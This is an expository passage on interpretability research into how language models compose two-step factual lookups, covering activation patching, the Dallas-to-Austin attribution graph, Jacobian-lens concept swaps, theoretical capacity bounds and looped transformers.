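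The logit lens can't show whether the model uses the intermediate answer, which on several tasks was visible even when the model got the question wrong. Khandelwal and Pavlick therefore tested its effect by moving vectors between tasks that share a first step. For example, one task is to find the antonym of "excessive", which is "insufficient", and translate it into German, while another is to do the same with "bogus" and "authentic" in Spanish. They took the vector from the German run in which the antonym was most readable and inserted it into the Spanish run. If the Spanish step uses the inserted antonym, "insuficiente" should become more likely, although neither run would normally produce it.

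On average, the patch lowered the score for the original Spanish answer by 0.95 but raised the score for the new Spanish answer by only 0.20. That rise is direct evidence that one step used another's output. The score for the German translation of the inserted antonym also rose, by 0.24, so the vector carried either the German answer or an instruction to translate into German. Effects were smaller for products and companies. For arithmetic, the patch mainly transferred the finished answer from the other run, which is no evidence of a shared second step.

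### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined a single chain in more detail in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They trained a substitute for the model's MLPs that has 30 million features, many with a recognisable meaning, and traced how these features influenced one another on this prompt.

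They grouped the features by meaning. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features, which promote the names of capitals in general. The Texas and "say a capital" groups then together promote "Austin", both directly and through features specific to saying "Austin".

This map describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues checked it by intervening in the real one. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features. The model then predicted other state capitals, mainly Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%). Inhibiting the "say a capital" features made it predict words that weren't capitals.

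The next experiment is the closest to calling get_capital on a computed argument. The researchers ran a prompt about the state containing Oakland and identified the California features. They then suppressed Texas in the Dallas prompt and activated California instead. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports the same test for four other places:

| Inserted features | City in the prompt they came from | Strength | New top answer |
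|---|---|---|---|
| California | Oakland | 2× | Sacramento, 97% |
| Georgia | Savannah | 2× | Atlanta, 78% |
| British Columbia | Vancouver | 8× | Victoria, 92% |
| China | Shanghai | 8× | Beijing, 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | Thessaloniki | 8× | Constantinople, 93% |

The model had inferred each of these places from a city. The rest of the mechanism worked with all five, even though the prompt still referred to a state. Places that aren't US states needed a stronger intervention, which suggests that they fit the mechanism less well.

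Still, the result doesn't require a function that computes a capital from a place. The model could output Austin because the Texas features and the "capital" features each raise its score, as in the sums that Chughtai and colleagues found in Pythia. A sum can also produce the right capital for a new place, as long as that place's features already raise its capital's score.

The map also contains a connection from Dallas to saying "Austin" that bypasses Texas, so the model seems to use the two-step route and a shortcut together for a single answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick sorted questions by how visible the intermediate answer was, but a question in either group might involve both routes.

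*Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compared the Dallas and Oakland prompts. Features in early layers often carried over when the city changed (a 64% transfer rate), while later features tended to promote one particular answer. So a general mechanism can end in components specific to one answer, such as "say Austin".

These are selected cases. Lindsey and colleagues say that their maps gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful maps capture only a small part of what the model does.

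### One concept, several questions

The Jacobian lens allows similar swaps on many more prompts, because it provides a direction for every word in the vocabulary. As *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains, it starts from the derivative of the final vector at a position t′ with respect to the vector h in layer ℓ at the same or an earlier position t. The researchers average this derivative over positions and 1,000 ordinary prompts:

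$$J_{\ell} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t .$$

Multiplying a vector by J and then by the unembedding ranks the words that the vector tends to make the model produce, now or later. The averaging removes effects specific to one prompt. Hernandez and colleagues averaged derivatives separately for each relation, whereas this lens uses the same matrix at a given layer whatever the relation.

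"The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires the model to infer "spider", and the lens shows that word in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. To replace it with "ant", the researchers took the lens directions for the two words as the columns of a matrix V and measured how much of each the vector h contained. They then exchanged the two amounts:

$$c = V^{\dagger} h, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + V\,(\text{swap}(c) - c) .$$

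Here V† is the pseudoinverse of V, and the rest of h stays the same. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-hop questions with randomly chosen replacements, the answer matching the new intermediate ranked first for 54% in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The swap might have worked only because the direction for "spider" already contains some "8". To check, the researchers also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers where each swap had an effect. Swapping the intermediate worked about 17% earlier in the network, so the model seems to use "spider" before it has the number of legs.

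The researchers also built a vector for each intermediate without using the lens. To get the one for China, they averaged activations from prompts that implied the country through different clues and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all intermediates. The part of these vectors that the lens can read accounted for only about 10% to 15% of their variance, but swapping that part changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the rest did so on 28%, and on only 6% when the researchers kept the lens-readable part from changing in response. Because each vector came from many clues and questions, the model seems to represent an inferred intermediate such as "China" in a common format that different second steps can use.

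Swapping France for China tested reuse more directly, since the same change redirected the model's answers to several kinds of question. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that swaps failed mostly where the lens had shown the original concept only weakly. Swaps of number words worked poorly, perhaps because the model represents small numbers in a way that doesn't match the lens directions for their names.

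But those prompts named the country, so the model didn't have to infer it. A more complete test would combine the two designs by having the model infer France from a landmark, making one fixed swap to China, and asking for the capital, language and currency. If all three answers changed, several lookups would be using the same computed argument.

### The price of a second step

Ravfogel and colleagues extended their theory of selectors to chains of relations. A question starts from one of N subjects and applies k of R relations in turn, as in "the mother of the wife of x". They proved that a transformer with k layers can answer every such question in a single pass. It can either repeat a complete lookup table in every layer or store the answers to all possible chains in each subject's vector, so that the layers only select among them.

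If the model can write down the result of each step, one layer is enough. The table gives the growth rates for 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, ignoring constant factors as before.

| Design | Vector size, two steps | MLP width, two steps | MLP width, three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table in every layer | 18 | 65,536 | 65,536 |
| All chains in the subject's vector | 3,074 | 3,072 | 49,152 |
| Steps written out | 194 | 192 | 192 |

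The second design grows quickly because two steps from Poland can lead to 16² = 256 answers, and three steps to 4,096. The model avoids this growth by writing the steps out. Once it has produced the word "Poland", it reads Poland's vector from its vocabulary, and the same selector can then find the capital. This is the closest a transformer comes to an ordinary function call, because the output of one lookup becomes the input of the next, with no need for a second copy.

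Ravfogel and colleagues also proved a lower limit for single-pass models. If D is the number of bits in one subject's vector, the attention and MLP weights must contain at least

$$\Big\lfloor \frac{N}{2R^{2k}} \Big\rfloor \big[R^{k}(\log_2 N - 1) - D\big] - R\,D$$

bits. The limit disappears when the vector is large enough to hold all the chains, as in the second design. It also disappears when there are too few subjects. With 16 relations and two steps, the first factor is zero unless N is at least 131,072. A separate limit for storing the facts applies only when the vectors are too small to hold them. For the 4,096 subjects in the table, the proof therefore doesn't rule out some cheaper single-pass design. It also assumes random facts and no errors, while real relations have patterns that a model could exploit.

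Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, had smaller compositionality gaps, as the general prediction suggests. Khandelwal and Pavlick found a gap of 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for the reasoning model o4-mini, and of 41% for DeepSeek-V3 and 31% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The models in each pair differ in other ways too, so written reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

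Running the same layers twice could let a model reuse the first pass's lookup in the second without writing anything down. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tested this with questions whose bridge entity had never appeared in a two-hop training example. An ordinary transformer and two existing models that loop through their layers answered almost none of them. They then designed looped models that pass the bridge entity to the second loop as a word's starting vector. Two of the three versions answered the questions almost perfectly when trained to predict only the final answer. When the models were trained to predict every word, as language models normally are, accuracy rose and then declined because the second step deteriorated, although the models could still recall both facts separately.
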